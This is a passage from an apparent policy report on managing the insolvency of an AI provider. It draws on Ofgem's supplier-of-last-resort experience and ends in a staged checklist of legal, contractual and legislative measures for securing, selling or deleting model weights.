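Utilities offer some evidence from real failures. *Supplier of Last Resort Test Exercise* (2003) sets out what Ofgem learned from testing its procedure for replacing an insolvent energy supplier. Between 2021 and 2025, Ofgem used that procedure and special administration to move 4.2 million household customers to new suppliers, according to its *Powering Trust* (2025). Supplies continued, but the failures added as much as £64 to an average annual bill. We can't tell from these transfers how much the earlier test helped, and moving a household to a new gas supplier is easier than moving a hospital to a new AI provider.

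### Checklist

| Stage | Current law permits | Needs a contract signed beforehand | Needs new legislation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | The European Commission to ask where the copies are; governments to hire advisers | Consent to share confidential information; cloud companies' agreement to list their copies | A duty to report cash, debts and copies to a regulator; penalties for leaking shared secrets |
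| Last week | The board to lock its own copies; Commerce to control exports of the weights | Cloud companies' agreement to lock copies on instruction; bonuses for essential engineers | An authority with power to lock every copy in its country; a duty to warn host countries |
| Day one | A Chapter 11 filing, a stay, sealed lists, and payments the judge approves | Loans from subsidiaries; six months of computing at a set price; step-in rights for health ministries | A duty to keep critical services running even if creditors lose money; automatic priority for government loans |
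| Handover and sale | A court-approved sale; reviews at the same time; exemptions for named engineers; governments paying for their own users | A backup bidder; a rule for dividing the sale money; help from engineers after a sale | A bridge company for critical services; faster reviews when the seller is insolvent |
| Last three months | Sale, storage or deletion with the judge's approval | Access to every site, even if rent is overdue; signed confirmation of deletion, with inspections | Power to order custody or deletion; a duty on every holder, including a buyer, to guard the weights |
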